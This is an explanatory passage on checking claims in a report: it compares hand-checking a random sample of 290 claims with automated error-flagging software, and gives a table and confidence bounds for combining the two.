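Hobbs and Hinson, who sell an automatic checker, argue that a safeguard can't depend on a tired person remembering to use it. At their own company, an AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with winning an appeal that he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, so nobody checked it before the message went out. Their software flagged it later. A random sample could easily have missed the error too.

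The council's report shows how much an automatic support check could add. Suppose 12 of the 290 claims are wrong, and the software has GauntletScore's average rates of missed errors and false alarms. It would flag about 60 claims, so rechecking the flags by hand would take as long as the random sample:

| | Person checks 60 random claims | Software checks all 290, person rechecks about 60 flags |
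|---|---|---|
| Errors found, on average | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| Errors left in the report | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Chance of catching a particular error | 21% | 77% |

The software is clearly better here for finding and removing errors. But the last column relies on a catch rate measured on other texts, where it ranged from 58% to 93%. If the software missed most of the errors in the council's report, rechecking every flag wouldn't reveal this, because the missed errors would be among the claims it passed. A random sample gives an upper limit on errors without assuming anything about the software.

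A reader who needs to show an error rate below 5% should use all 60 checks on a random sample of the 290 claims. If they instead used 20 on the claims that the software flags as most doubtful and drew the other 40 at random from the remaining 270, up to 18 of those 270 could still be wrong even if the 40 contained no errors. That is more than the 14 the reader will tolerate. If the aim is to make the report as accurate as possible, it is better to use the checks on the flagged claims.

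With 120 checks, the reader could do both. They would recheck the 60 flagged claims, correct any errors, and then check 60 drawn at random from the 230 that the software passed. If all 60 are correct, the reader can be 95% confident that at most nine of the 230 are wrong, however inaccurate the software is. Including the ten key claims, this takes just under 22 hours, compared with 50 for checking every claim by hand.
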